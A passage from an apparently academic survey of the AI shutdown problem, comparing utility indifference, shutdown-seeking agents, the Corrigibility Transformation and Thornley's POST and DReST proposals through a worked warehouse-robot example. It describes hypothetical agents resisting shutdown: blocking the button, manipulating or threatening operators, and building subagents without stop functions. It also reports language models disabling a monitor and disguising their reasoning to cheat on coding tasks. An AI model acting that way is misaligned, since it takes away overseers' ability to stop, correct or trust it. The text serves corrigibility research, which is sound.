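In this example, the robot decides to obey, but shutdown has not happened, because S includes the scheduling program. If the program makes the shipment regardless of what the operator decides, asking her is worth 1. A model that treated the robot's decision to obey as the shutdown event would give asking her a value of 5. The diagram can also represent the opposite case, in which the operator pulls the plug and shutdown happens regardless of what the robot decides.

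Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions, which they name obedience, vigilance and caution.

Obedience means that

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

Here H = 0 is a request to shut down and S = 0 is the shutdown event. The "do" means that the modeler sets the request directly, even when the human would not have made one. Without the "do", an agent could satisfy the condition by manipulating the human into never asking. The condition applies to S rather than D₂, so the robot with the scheduling program is not obedient, even though it switched off its motors.

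Vigilance is a condition on the human that the agent has to ensure. A vigilant human requests shutdown whenever shutting the agent down has a higher expected utility than letting it continue, given what she can observe. She may also request shutdown unnecessarily. An agent that deceived her into letting harmful work continue would violate this condition.

Caution means that if the agent were shut down, the human's expected utility would be at least 0. This prevents the agent from making itself indispensable. Suppose its work is worth −8, but it has arranged things so that shutting it down would be worth −9. A vigilant human would let it continue, so it could do harm while remaining obedient.

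### What the theorem guarantees

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable agent gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. A vigilant human asks the agent to stop whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and an obedient agent does so. The human therefore does at least as well on average as if the agent always shut down, and caution means that always shutting down gives an expected utility of at least 0.

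Zero means something different here than in the off-switch game. Carey and Everitt use it for a neutral level of utility, below which they would not call the agent beneficial. The utility of stopping can be above or below zero, so somebody has to estimate how harmful stopping is. The theorem assumes that this harm isn't too large, but does not make stopping safer.

The assumption also concerns only the average utility of stopping. If stopping has a utility of 1 in 95% of cases and a disastrous −19 in the other 5%, its expected utility is 0 and the agent still counts as cautious. Carey and Everitt assume that the utility function already reflects any aversion to risk, so a modeler who finds this unacceptable has to assign the disaster a lower utility.

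Obedience and vigilance also benefit the human without caution. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent has both properties exactly when it leaves the human better off than shutdown would, even if her values and behavior change, as long as she would still be vigilant. They contrast this with a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user requests, but still shuts down whenever the user's real values call for it. The chatbot benefits a user with those values, but gives an expected utility of −1 to someone who wants it to obey, compared with 0 for shutting down. The CIRL approach aims for this kind of agreement with the human's values, so it can also produce an agent that ignores instructions.

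A designer could in principle have an agent maximize its task reward subject to the three conditions. Carey and Everitt concede that checking vigilance and caution directly requires the human's utility function, and that a designer with that function could have the agent maximize it instead. They suggest approximations, such as using attainable utility preservation to encourage caution. Vigilance may be harder to approximate because the definition requires vigilance with probability 1.

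Obedience requires a definition of shutdown, though not knowledge of human values. Carey and Everitt note that pulling the plug may be dangerous if a system controls an electricity network, and ineffective if it has outsourced its work to other agents. Ideally, they write, the agent would stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user. Their formal definition is narrower, since S covers the agent and its subagents, and the modeler has to decide what counts as a subagent. If the modeler treats the conveyor from the earlier example as a machine rather than a subagent, the robot can count as shut down while the conveyor is still running.

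## Shutdown as a goal with its own utility function

Carey and Everitt's definition of obedience requires an agent to stop when a human asks, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to. In *Corrigibility*, Soares and colleagues try to supply one by combining two utility functions. The normal utility function, U_N, scores the agent's ordinary work. Once somebody presses a shutdown button, the shutdown utility function, U_S, replaces it, so the agent then has stopping as its goal.

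In the model, the agent takes a first action, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and then takes a second action. The press is the shutdown request, and the second action determines whether the agent stops. Most of the difficulties arise because the agent can predict how its first action will affect the chance of a press.

Soares and colleagues want the combined utility function to meet five requirements. The agent should shut down if someone presses the button. It should have no reason to prevent or cause a press. It should build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal goal.

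### Switching from one function to the other

To fit this model, the warehouse robot has to make its first choice before the operator presses the button. At step 0, it can leave the button alone or block it for a penalty of 2. If it leaves the button alone, the operator will almost certainly press it, and the chance that she doesn't is too small to affect the figures below. Working from step 1 is worth 9, as before. After a press, U_S gives 1 for stopping and 0 for carrying on.

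The simplest design uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Leaving the button alone is then worth 1 and blocking it is worth 9 − 2 = 7, so the robot blocks it.

If U_S gives 20 for stopping instead, the robot leaves the button alone, but it also tries to make the operator press it when she didn't intend to. Suppose she plans to let the robot work, but it can provoke her into pressing the button at a penalty of 2. Provoking her is worth 20 − 2 = 18 and working is worth 9, so the robot provokes her.

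A shutdown function that assigns 1 to stopping and one that assigns 20 represent the same preference about the second action. The value assigned to stopping matters only because the robot compares it with U_N when choosing its first action. If preventing or causing a press lowers utility by 2, any value between 7 and 11 gives the robot no reason to do either. The range narrows toward 9 as this loss gets smaller.

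Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, found the same balance in a simulated car factory. An agent earned 2 for each petrol car until the public pressed a button to end petrol production, after which electric cars were its only profitable product. It could give up a tenth of its output to lobby for an earlier or later press. Holtman tried seven rewards for an electric car built after the press. The agent lobbied for a delay when the reward was 1.5 or less, for an earlier press when it was 2.5 or more, and not at all when it was 2.

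### Making the two branches equal

A fixed payoff of 9 for stopping would work for the warehouse robot only while its prospects stay the same. If it found a faster route and its work became worth 18, blocking would be worth 16, more than the 9 for stopping, so the robot would block. If orders fell and its work became worth 4, it would give up 2 to get the 9 for stopping. Soares and colleagues make the same point with an agent that wins the lottery after its designers have set the payoff.

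They therefore use a correction that the agent calculates for itself, based on an idea of Stuart Armstrong's called utility indifference:

if nobody presses: U = U_N

if somebody presses: U = U_S + f(a₁)

f(a₁) = E[U_N if nobody presses, given a₁] − E[U_S if somebody presses, given a₁]

Here a₁ is the first action and E is the expected value. If the robot leaves the button alone, the correction is 9 − 1 = 8, so a press is worth 1 + 8 = 9, the same as working. If U_S instead gives 20 for stopping, the correction is 9 − 20 = −11, and a press is again worth 20 − 11 = 9.

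| First action and what follows | Switching, stopping worth 1 | Switching, stopping worth 20 | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone, operator presses | 1 | 20 | 9 |
| Leave the button alone, operator doesn't press | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Block the button | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Provoke a press | −1 | 18 | 7 |

The robot still stops after a press. The correction doesn't depend on the second action, so it adds 8 to both options. Stopping is worth 9 and carrying on is worth 8.

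Soares and colleagues prove that before the button is pressed, an agent with this utility function acts exactly like an agent that has only U_N and believes that nobody will press the button. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls this behavior "effective disbelief" and lists it among the aims of such methods. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that indifference is equivalent, in a certain sense, to ignorance of the event.

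The robot's actual beliefs can remain accurate: it can correctly predict a 99% chance of a press without that prediction affecting its first action. The safely interruptible Q-learning robot, by contrast, accepted a permanent stop only because it overestimated the value of its future.

### Harm that the correction cancels

An agent that acts as if nobody will press the button has no reason to prepare for a press. Suppose the warehouse robot is writing software for a fleet of forklifts, and adding a stop function would delay its work and lower its utility by 0.01. Without that function, the forklifts would keep driving after a press, an outcome to which U_S assigns −1,000.

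| Forklift software | Value if nobody presses | U_S after a press | Correction | Value after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a stop function | 8.99 | 1 | 7.99 | 8.99 |
| Without a stop function | 9 | −1,000 | 1,009 | 9 |

The robot leaves out the stop function. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the saving and however bad the result under U_S, so the design fails their requirement about new agents. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopedia-style article on the proposal, traces the fault to the minus sign in front of U_S, which means that anything that makes a button press worse also increases the compensation. If the compensation were fixed instead, the agent would disapprove of future versions of itself that used a different figure.

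The robot also has no incentive to keep its own button working. If the button breaks and repairing it costs 0.01, the robot won't repair it. If blocking the button earned 0.01 instead of costing 2, blocking would be worth 9.01 and the robot would block. The correction makes the robot indifferent to whether the button is pressed, but not to the costs and benefits of actions that affect the button.

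Carey suggests fixing the simpler form of indifference that fails in the same way by giving the robot the utility it would expect from avoiding shutdown. In this example, that would raise the value of a press to 9.01 and remove the gain from blocking. But the robot would then slightly prefer a press to being left to work, which is worth 9.

Carey and Everitt prove in *Human Control* that indifference can produce a weak form of shutdown instructability if, among other things, the agent can still obey a shutdown request no matter what it did earlier. In the forklift example, someone other than the agent would have to guarantee that the fleet can stop.

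Holtman claims that a different safety layer meets all five requirements, including the one about new agents. The proofs cover a large set of "non-hostile universes", in which no outside force is strong enough to break the layer. Holtman also mentions a later example of an agent that meets every requirement but is still less corrigible than its designers would like, which suggests the list is incomplete.

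### Managing the news

The correction also gives an agent a reason to arrange for its shutdown button to be pressed when it has bad luck. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that receives 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can either watch the toss or build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

Watching is worth 5. If the agent builds the arm, the button goes unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected value given no press is 10. The correction makes the outcome with a press worth 10 as well. Building the arm is therefore worth 10, even though the coin still lands tails half the time.

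By the same reasoning, the agent would remove a mechanism that pressed the button after good news. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit to doing damage whenever it got bad news, so that somebody else would press it. This is much worse than building an arm, and it violates the requirement that the agent not cause a button press.

Arbital discusses replacing the correction with fixed weights, such as 75% for U_N without a press and 25% for U_S with one, whatever the real probability of a press. This fixes the forklift case, because the −1,000 now counts against leaving out the stop function. But the agent can still manage the news by tying button presses to bad outcomes. For example, it could buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and then act as if it had a 75% chance of winning.

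Soares and colleagues suggest that the agent could reason counterfactually, considering what would happen if the button stayed unpressed for some outside reason. The coin would then still land tails half the time, so the agent would gain nothing from the arm. Arbital describes a proposal of this kind by Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor, but cautions that such an agent might misbehave because it can no longer use the real correlation between the button and the rest of the world. There is a plausible way to fix the news problem, but the forklift problem follows directly from requiring the agent to act like a pure U_N maximizer before the button is pressed.

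### What the shutdown function should reward

All of this assumes that the designers already have a good U_S, which Soares and colleagues call unrealistic. A program on a single computer could save itself to disk and turn off the power, but an agent that is constructing a building has no simple way to stop. Halting its machines at once might endanger people nearby, while dismantling everything it had started could keep parts of the agent running for days. Arbital's informal description is that the agent should end its tasks with as little further impact as possible and then stop optimizing.

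Suppose the operator presses the button while the warehouse robot is holding a pallet in the air and a conveyor is running. Dropping the pallet does 10 units of damage. Lowering it takes one step, and switching off the conveyor takes three more. If U_S subtracts 1 for each step of delay and 10 for the damage, the choices are

stop at once: −10

lower the pallet, then stop: −1

lower the pallet, switch off the conveyor, then stop: −4

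The robot lowers the pallet and leaves the conveyor on. If U_S also subtracts 5 for a running conveyor, the first two choices are worth −15 and −6, so the robot switches the conveyor off. The goal "be off" doesn't determine any of these numbers, and the indifference correction doesn't either, because it adds the same amount to all three choices.

An agent may never stop if its shutdown utility function doesn't penalize delay. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a forklift is still running, which would mean a loss of 100, and each check by the robot removes nine-tenths of the remaining chance. The first check reduces the expected loss from 10 to 1, and the second reduces it from 1 to 0.1. If each check carries a delay penalty of 1, the robot checks once and stops. If there is no penalty, every further check still reduces the expected loss, so the robot keeps checking. Soares and colleagues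 raise a similar concern about telling an agent to preserve its shutdown behavior "at all costs", since it might use large amounts of resources to verify repeatedly that it could still stop.

The designers also have to decide whether U_S covers restarts. If it rewards every step spent off, the robot has a reason to disable its power switch before stopping. If it rewards each act of stopping, the robot has a reason to get itself switched back on so that it can stop again.

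### An agent whose only goal is to stop

Soares and colleagues rejected the idea of an agent that seeks shutdown because such an agent might manipulate people into shutting it down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) defends the idea and drops the normal utility function. The agent's only final goal is shutdown, and it does useful work because its designers put obstacles between it and the off switch. For example, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe and give the agent access in exchange for completed tasks.

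The goal also serves as a tripwire. If the agent learns to break the codes that protect the safe, it uses this ability to switch itself off. Martin and colleagues proposed something similar using negative rewards, but Goldstein and Robinson pay more attention to how such an agent could be useful. They also argue that an agent seeking shutdown is less likely to spend endless resources checking that it has succeeded, because it can't do anything once it has shut down. An agent that has made a thousand paperclips, by contrast, can keep recounting them.

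The manipulation objection is easy to reproduce in the warehouse example. Suppose shutdown is worth 20 whenever it happens, γ is 0.9, and the operator has promised to switch the robot off after ten steps of work. The promised shutdown has a discounted value of 20 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 7. If smashing crates would make her switch the robot off after one step, the discounted value would be 18, so the robot smashes crates.

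Goldstein and Robinson reply that the designers should change the environment so that misbehavior is a worse route to shutdown than work. One method is a "slow shutdown", which reduces the agent's computing power until it can't do more harm or speed up the process, but delays turning it off completely. If smashing crates leads to a slow shutdown lasting 20 steps, it is worth only about 2.4, so the robot does its work. In this example, the slow shutdown has to last longer than the job. If the robot didn't discount the future, delay alone wouldn't deter it.

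This reply works if the operator can slow the robot down before it does serious harm. Commenters on an earlier draft of Goldstein and Robinson's *Shutdown-Seeking AI* worried about an agent that threatens to blow up a building unless somebody switches it off. People can normally respond to an AI's threat by shutting it down, which prevents it from pursuing its goal. But shutting down a shutdown-seeking AI gives it what it demands. Another commenter suggested that people should commit to giving in immediately, because this would at least stop the agent and let its designers improve the next one.

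The draft argued that successful manipulation would not significantly harm people, because the AI would only shut itself down. This overlooks the harm the AI might do while trying to persuade them. The published paper instead treats manipulation as a problem of environment design, and argues that a decisive objection would have to prove that no suitable environment is possible. That is a high bar for critics, since supporters would also need some evidence that they can build such an environment before relying on the proposal.

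Goldstein and Robinson suggest starting with shutdown-seeking agents during development and then deploying agents with other goals. They acknowledge that the deployed agents would lack the tripwire, and that a shutdown-seeking agent might resist attempts to change its goal, since a new goal could make shutdown less likely.

Goldstein and Robinson consider shutdown easier to define than human flourishing, and propose that the agent could aim to reduce its computing use below a threshold. A commenter on the draft asked what this would mean for a system that runs as many short-lived copies or trains new models. Stopping one copy achieves little, but an agent that identified with every copy could go to dangerous lengths to stop them all. They reply that a capable agent would probably have some representation of itself, and that designers could define shutdown relative to it. The designers would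 then have to check that representation.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* keeps the normal goal and changes how the agent receives credit for pursuing it. The paper treats shutdown as one kind of goal update, which arrives through a channel the designers have approved. It first gives the agent a way to refuse updates without penalty, so every action comes in two versions, one that refuses updates and one that accepts them.

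The free refusal removes the reason to pay for blocking the button. For the warehouse robot, leaving the button alone and refusing to stop is worth 9, while blocking it is worth 7. The construction then scores both versions of an action by what the refusing version would be worth, and adds a small bonus δ for accepting:

new reward = value of the action under the normal goal if the agent refuses updates + δ if it accepts them

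| Action | Value under the normal goal | New reward, with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone and refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Leave the button alone and accept | 0 | 9.5 |
| Block the button and refuse | 7 | 7 |
| Block the button and accept | 7 | 7.5 |

The robot leaves the button alone and lets itself be shut down. Its new goal has a discount factor of 0, but the prediction in the formula still includes the long-term value of its work. The robot receives the reward when it selects an action, before carrying it out, so a later shutdown can't take the reward away.

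The paper proves that the transformed goal gives an agent no incentive to avoid approved updates, and that the agent performs as well as the original until someone sends one. The performance result assumes that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent has. The proof also excludes goals that include their own preservation. The transformed agent also accepts interruptions in the middle of an action.

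This approach avoids the coin problem. If the coin agent builds the arm, the new reward depends on what would happen if the arm pressed the button and the agent refused to stop. The coin would still land tails half the time, so building the arm is worth 5, the same as watching. Utility indifference has the coin problem because it considers only cases where nobody presses the button.

The basic version doesn't solve the forklift problem. The robot leaves out the stop function because doing so is worth 9 if the agent refuses updates, while including it is worth 8.99. An extension subtracts a penalty, larger than any possible gain, for creating agents that don't accept updates. But the designers have to know which actions create such agents, and the paper leaves a general definition to others.

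The robot also still has a reason to disable its own button if doing so adds any reward. If blocking earned 0.01, its new reward with acceptance would be 9.51, compared with 9.5 for leaving the button alone. The robot would still be willing to accept a request, but the request could no longer reach it. The paper acknowledges that preventing updates must reduce the agent's reward at least slightly, and that an agent may prevent its shutdown as an unintended side effect.

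### How the transformation performed

In the paper's first experiment, small neural networks learned to reach a target in a grid. On the way they crossed two tiles, each with a 90% chance of triggering a shutdown. One tile represented an approved shutdown channel and the other an unapproved one, and the agent could disable either tile with a button. When both tiles were active, 89% of the 64 transformed agents accepted an approved shutdown, close to the maximum possible. None of the four comparison methods reached 10%.

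Forcing agents to accept approved shutdowns was a poor substitute, because 62.5% of these agents disabled the approved tile before reaching it. Offering a large reward for shutdown also failed in this grid. In a second experiment, where agents received updates while collecting fruit, the large reward did about as well as the transformation as long as fruit was plentiful.

A third experiment tested three language models on coding problems that they could solve only by cheating. The prompt included a warning that a monitor would shut a model down if its reasoning showed that it intended to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of cases. With a prompt based on the transformation, this rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%.

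The grid results are better evidence for the construction than the language model results. The transformed prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor". A model could follow that instruction without having learned the transformed goal. The paper suggests that applying the transformation in training would probably be more robust, and leaves this to future experiments.

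### Pursuing a stop and undergoing one

The transformation makes an agent willing to accept a stop, but it doesn't specify how the agent should stop. U_S does, at least in principle. A robot that pursues U_S can lower its pallet, warn people nearby and look for a forklift the operator has forgotten. If the operator cuts the power instead, none of this happens unless someone has prepared for it.

But a robot can pursue shutdown as a goal only while it is still running. The operator may have pressed the button because she no longer trusts the robot's judgment, yet under U_S she has to rely on that judgment until the robot decides it has finished. If the robot is wrong about which machines are dangerous, an orderly shutdown could be worse than a sudden one. Cutting the power doesn't depend on the robot's beliefs or on the quality of U_S.

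An advanced agent still has no reason to keep an imposed stop, which is the weakness Yudkowsky saw in interruption code. U_S was supposed to solve this by making the shutdown routine part of the goal, but under utility indifference the agent still has no reason to preserve the routine.

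## Shutdown as the length of a trajectory

Utility indifference makes an agent value being stopped exactly as much as carrying on. An agent might instead be unable to rank the two, as a person may be unable to rank a career in law against one in music, and so have no preference about how long it runs. A modeler can express this by treating shutdown as the end of a trajectory, so that an earlier shutdown makes the trajectory shorter. The philosopher Elliott Thornley developed the idea alongside three theorems about how agents with more ordinary preferences treat their shutdown buttons.

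### Prevent, leave or cause

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. The agent believes that the chance of a press at the next step is f if it tries to prevent one, g if it leaves the button alone and h if it tries to cause one, with f < g < h. A press shuts the agent down immediately, so the model treats the shutdown request and the shutdown as a single event. The actions affect only the chance of a press.

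The result is easy to see for an agent with a utility function. Suppose f, g and h are 10%, 50% and 90%, and carrying on is worth 9.

| Value of being off | Prevent | Leave | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 12 | 9.3 | 10.5 | 11.7 |

Leaving the button alone is never the only best action, because its chance of a press lies between the other two. Thornley's first theorem reaches this conclusion without assuming a utility function. It needs six conditions, which concern lotteries, meaning probability distributions over trajectories:

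- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what will follow each action at the next step and judges the action by that prediction.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent doesn't care in itself whether it tried to influence the button.
- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: moving probability between outcomes that the agent values equally makes no difference to it.
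- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one.

Under these conditions, an agent that has a preference about whether the button is pressed will reliably try to cause or prevent a press accordingly.

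In the proof, P is the future in which somebody presses the button and U is the future in which nobody does. By Backward Induction, the agent treats preventing, leaving and causing as lotteries that give P with probabilities f, g and h respectively, and otherwise U. If the agent prefers U to P, Better Chances implies that it prefers the lottery with the smallest chance of P, so it tries to prevent a press.

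The other conditions are needed because a trajectory records the agent's past actions, so each action has its own version of P and U. The two indifference conditions make the agent value these versions equally, and Transitivity then extends its preference between one version of P and one version of U to all the others. Option Set Independence ensures that a third action doesn't change how the agent compares two others.

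Thornley's second theorem shows that an agent with complete preferences is likely to have a preference about the button, which is why the earlier theorem matters. Complete preferences mean that for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short or a long trajectory, and prefers more facts to fewer at each length. There are 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between 3 facts in a short trajectory and 2 in a long one, it must prefer 3 facts in a long trajectory to 3 in a short one. It can therefore be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs, so it has a preference in at least 30.

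The third theorem covers cases where manipulating the button can reduce the agent's success. It shows that an agent willing to trade some success now for more later will in some cases also give up success now to prevent or cause a later shutdown. An agent that would rather discover 101 facts at step 2 than 50 at step 1 may give up all 50 to avoid being shut down at step 2. More patient agents give up more, as the warehouse robot would with a higher γ.

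### What a request changes

Thorstad's objection that a request is evidence applies to this model too. Suppose the operator presses the button only if the pallets are going to the wrong customers, which happens half the time. Work is worth 9 if the customers are right and −9 if they are wrong, and being off is worth 0. If nobody presses the button, the robot can infer that the customers are right, but only if it hasn't disabled the button. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.5, and disabling it is worth 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 9 = 0.

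The first theorem doesn't cover this case. It assumes that the agent's action changes only the chance of a press, and that the future without a press is the same whichever action the agent took. Here that future is worse if the robot disabled the button.

A request also changes the agent's history. A robot could therefore prefer a trajectory in which nobody tried to stop it to one in which it thwarted its operator, even if it moves the same pallets in both. The theorem excludes such agents by assuming Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

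A defender can answer that the evidence only matters to an agent that cares about the same things as the operator. If a robot is rewarded for every pallet it moves, whoever receives it, the request gives it no reason to find its work less attractive. Thornley is mainly concerned with agents like this one, whose goals have turned out wrong. And if the evidence persuades an agent that it would be better off if the button were pressed, the theorem predicts that it will try to cause a press whenever that is the only thing it can influence, which the operator doesn't want either.

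Thornley also considers training agents to dislike manipulating the shutdown button, but it is hard to know what they have learned. An agent penalized for blocking access to the button may learn to avoid only that, and still build a decoy button, mislead people or enlist another agent. Its dislike may also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity. These problems are a reason not to rely on such training alone, but they don't show that it will fail.

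The theorems are more useful for finding where a solution might lie than for predicting what trained agents will do. Thornley presents them this way because an agent that is certain to leave the button alone must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley chose to give up completeness.

### No preference between lengths

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Such an agent has many preferences between trajectories in which it is shut down after the same length of time, but none between trajectories in which it is shut down after different lengths of time.

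*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) defines preference in terms of behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random, whatever the exact probabilities.

Decision theorists call this lack of preference a preferential gap, and it differs from indifference. Suppose the warehouse robot chooses at random between moving 3 pallets in a short run and 3 in a long run, and also between 3 in a short run and 5 in a long run. If it were indifferent in both cases, transitivity would make it indifferent between 3 and 5 pallets in a long run. But it always chooses 5. An agent with a preferential gap has incomplete preferences, so the second and third theorems don't apply to it. The first theorem doesn't imply any manipulation either, because it assumes a preference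 between the pressed and unpressed futures.

### From POST to neutrality

Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses at random between a short and a long run need not resist shutdown half the time, because agents in the real world never face such a simple choice. Allowing shutdown might give a 99% chance of a short run and a 1% chance of a long one, while resisting reverses the odds. Both lengths remain possible either way, so they call the two options same-length lotteries. They argue that a competent agent shouldn't assign a probability of exactly zero to any length, because no later evidence could correct it.

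The first step is to extend POST from trajectories to lotteries. If two lotteries have no possible trajectory lengths in common, the agent lacks a preference between any outcome of one and any outcome of the other, so it seems unreasonable for the agent to prefer one lottery to the other.

Lotteries whose lengths partly overlap are harder. Suppose an agent wants money for its user, and three cases are equally likely.

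| Option | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

A earns more than B in the first two cases, and the agent can't compare them in the third because the lengths differ, so it seems natural to prefer A. By the same reasoning, the agent prefers B to C, C to D, D to E, E to F and F to A, so its preferences are circular. Thornley and colleagues conclude that a competent agent would have no preferences between lotteries of this kind. Their argument assumes that an agent with any such preferences must have the ones in the table or a longer table like it, a premise they call Non-Arbitrariness.

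The next premise is that an agent with no preference between some outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. Thornley and colleagues illustrate this with an ice cream shop that chooses a customer's free flavor by spinning a wheel. The server offers to bias the wheel for a dollar, and a customer with no preference between the flavors declines.

Together, these steps imply neutrality. Suppose options X and Y can produce the same set of lengths. If X is better than Y at some length and at least as good at every other length, a neutral agent chooses X, whatever the probabilities of the lengths. It won't accept a worse outcome at one length, with no gain at any other, to shift probability between lengths.

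The argument depends mostly on the premise that the agent won't sacrifice anything to make one length more likely. Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that violates this premise is being wasteful, because whenever it chooses between lengths at random, it could change its own probabilities without sacrificing anything. They expect training to remove this kind of waste. These are good reasons to accept the premise if the agent randomizes because it has no interest in the length of its run. But an agent could learn to randomize in the situations it meets in training and still make sacrifices for a longer run in a situation that looks different. Thornley and colleagues describe their argument as plausible but somewhat speculative, and propose testing it.

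### The robot that doesn't pay

To apply neutrality to the warehouse robot, we assume that complying and blocking each leave some chance of a short run and some chance of a long one. In a short run, the robot is off from step 1. In a long run, it works from step 1 to step 20 and is off from step 21. That work is worth about 7.9 at step 0. Blocking has its usual penalty of 2 whether the run is short or long.

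| | Value of a short run | Value of a long run | Chance of a long run | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0 | 7.9 | 1% | 0.08 |
| Block | −2 | 5.9 | 99% | 5.8 |

A robot that maximizes its expected return blocks the request. A neutral robot compares the options separately for each run length. It complies because complying is better by 2 in both the short run and the long run. Changing the 99% to 99.9%, or the long run to a thousand steps, makes no difference.

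The result holds only if blocking leaves the robot worse off at some length and better off at none. Thornley and colleagues argue that this is almost always so, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could use for its goals. But neutrality removes only the robot's interest in a longer run, so if blocking gave the robot an extra 0.01 at either length, it would still block, as it would under utility indifference.

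Sometimes an action is worse at one length and better at another, and neutrality gives no verdict. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply a stronger requirement called Neutrality+, under which the agent picks the option with the higher total

u(X given length 1) + u(X given length 2) + …

where u is the agent's utility at each possible length. This is expected utility with the probabilities of the lengths removed. The agent acts roughly like a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect when they will die.

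Suppose the robot would block the request by driving into an aisle where a long run earns 3 more. Blocking is then worth −2 in a short run and 8.9 in a long one, for a total of 6.9. Complying still totals 7.9, so the robot complies. If the aisle earned 5 more instead of 3, blocking would total 8.9 and the robot would block. It would be blocking to reach the better aisle rather than to get a longer run, but the operator would be just as unable to stop it.

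### When every trajectory is equally long

POST constrains an agent's preferences only if trajectories can end at different times. If "off" is an absorbing state in a model that runs forever, every trajectory has infinitely many steps, including the one in which the robot shuts down at step 1, so there are no trajectories of different lengths for POST to forbid preferences between. The original warehouse robot, which gets 0 for being off and 7 for blocking, then satisfies POST and still blocks every stop request.

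The modeler can fix this by defining length as the time to shutdown, the number of steps before the robot enters "off". The modeler then has to specify whether events after shutdown matter. If they don't, the robot has no reason to lower a pallet before it stops, just as when shutdown ends an episode. If they do, a neutral robot would start the conveyor from the earlier example, because a running conveyor earns more after shutdown whether the run was short or long.

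A reply in the discussion under *Towards shutdownable agents*, a post about later experiments with this method, similarly concedes that a POST agent will create subagents if doing so looks worthwhile at every trajectory length. The reply adds that copies of the agent would also be neutral, and that the agent wouldn't give anything up to create them secretly, so people could probably notice and intervene. The point about copies is less reassuring for a conveyor, which isn't a copy of the robot and has no preferences.

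The modeler also has to decide which stops count as shutdown. If a flat battery counts, charging makes a long run more likely but takes time away from work, so a neutral robot may let its battery run down. If a flat battery only interrupts the robot's work, charging can be worth the time.

The unit of time also matters under Neutrality+. In the example with the aisle that earns 3 more, blocking loses 2 in a short run and gains 1 in a long one, so the robot complies. If the model distinguishes three long lengths instead of one, and blocking gains 1 at each of them, the total change is −2 + 3 = 1 and the robot blocks. To keep the robot complying, the modeler has to scale down the utilities of the long runs. With infinitely many possible lengths, the modeler also has to choose scales that keep the sum finite.

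Suppose an operator wants to pause the robot for a repair by switching it off at steps 1 to 3, and will shut it down for good at step 21 in any case. The pause removes about 2.44 of the robot's discounted reward, and the penalty for blocking it is still 2.

| What counts as length | Length with the pause | Length without it | Does the robot pay to avoid the pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps before the first shutdown | 1 | 21 | No |
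| Steps before the final shutdown | 21 | 21 | Yes |
| Steps of work | 17 | 20 | No |

(The first two rows count step 0.) Under the middle definition, the robot would accept a permanent stop but resist a repair. Suppose instead that length counts steps of work, and the operator promises three extra steps at the end to make up for the pause. Both runs would then contain 20 steps of work, but the paused run's work would come later and be worth about 2.1 less. The robot would block this pause, although it would have accepted one without the extra steps. Counting to the first shutdown avoids both problems, but it gives a three-step repair and permanent scrapping the same length, so the robot can strongly prefer one to the other.

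### A reward for varying the length

An ordinary reward function teaches an agent to pick whichever length pays best. Thornley and colleagues therefore designed one called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent plays the same task many times. Each attempt is a mini-episode, and a series of them makes up a meta-episode. Collecting a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

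Here i is the number of the current mini-episode, k is the number of available lengths, and N is how many times the agent has already chosen its current length in this meta-episode. The constant λ is between 0 and 1. The number m is the highest total value of coins that the agent could collect at that length, so c/m is the fraction of this maximum that it collected.

If the agent has used every length equally often, N equals (i − 1)/k and the first factor is 1. With two lengths and λ at 0.9, the factor in the second mini-episode is about 0.95 if the agent repeats its first length and about 1.05 if it switches. If the agent chose the same length 64 times in a row, the factor would fall to about 0.04.

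An agent with a memory could earn the most by alternating between lengths. But the agent here can't tell one mini-episode from another, so it has to use the same probabilities in all of them. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is then to choose each length with equal probability and collect as much as possible at whichever length comes up. Without the division by m, the length with more coins would keep some of its advantage.

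They use two scores to measure the result:

Usefulness = sum over lengths of (probability of the length) × (coins collected at that length / most coins available at that length)
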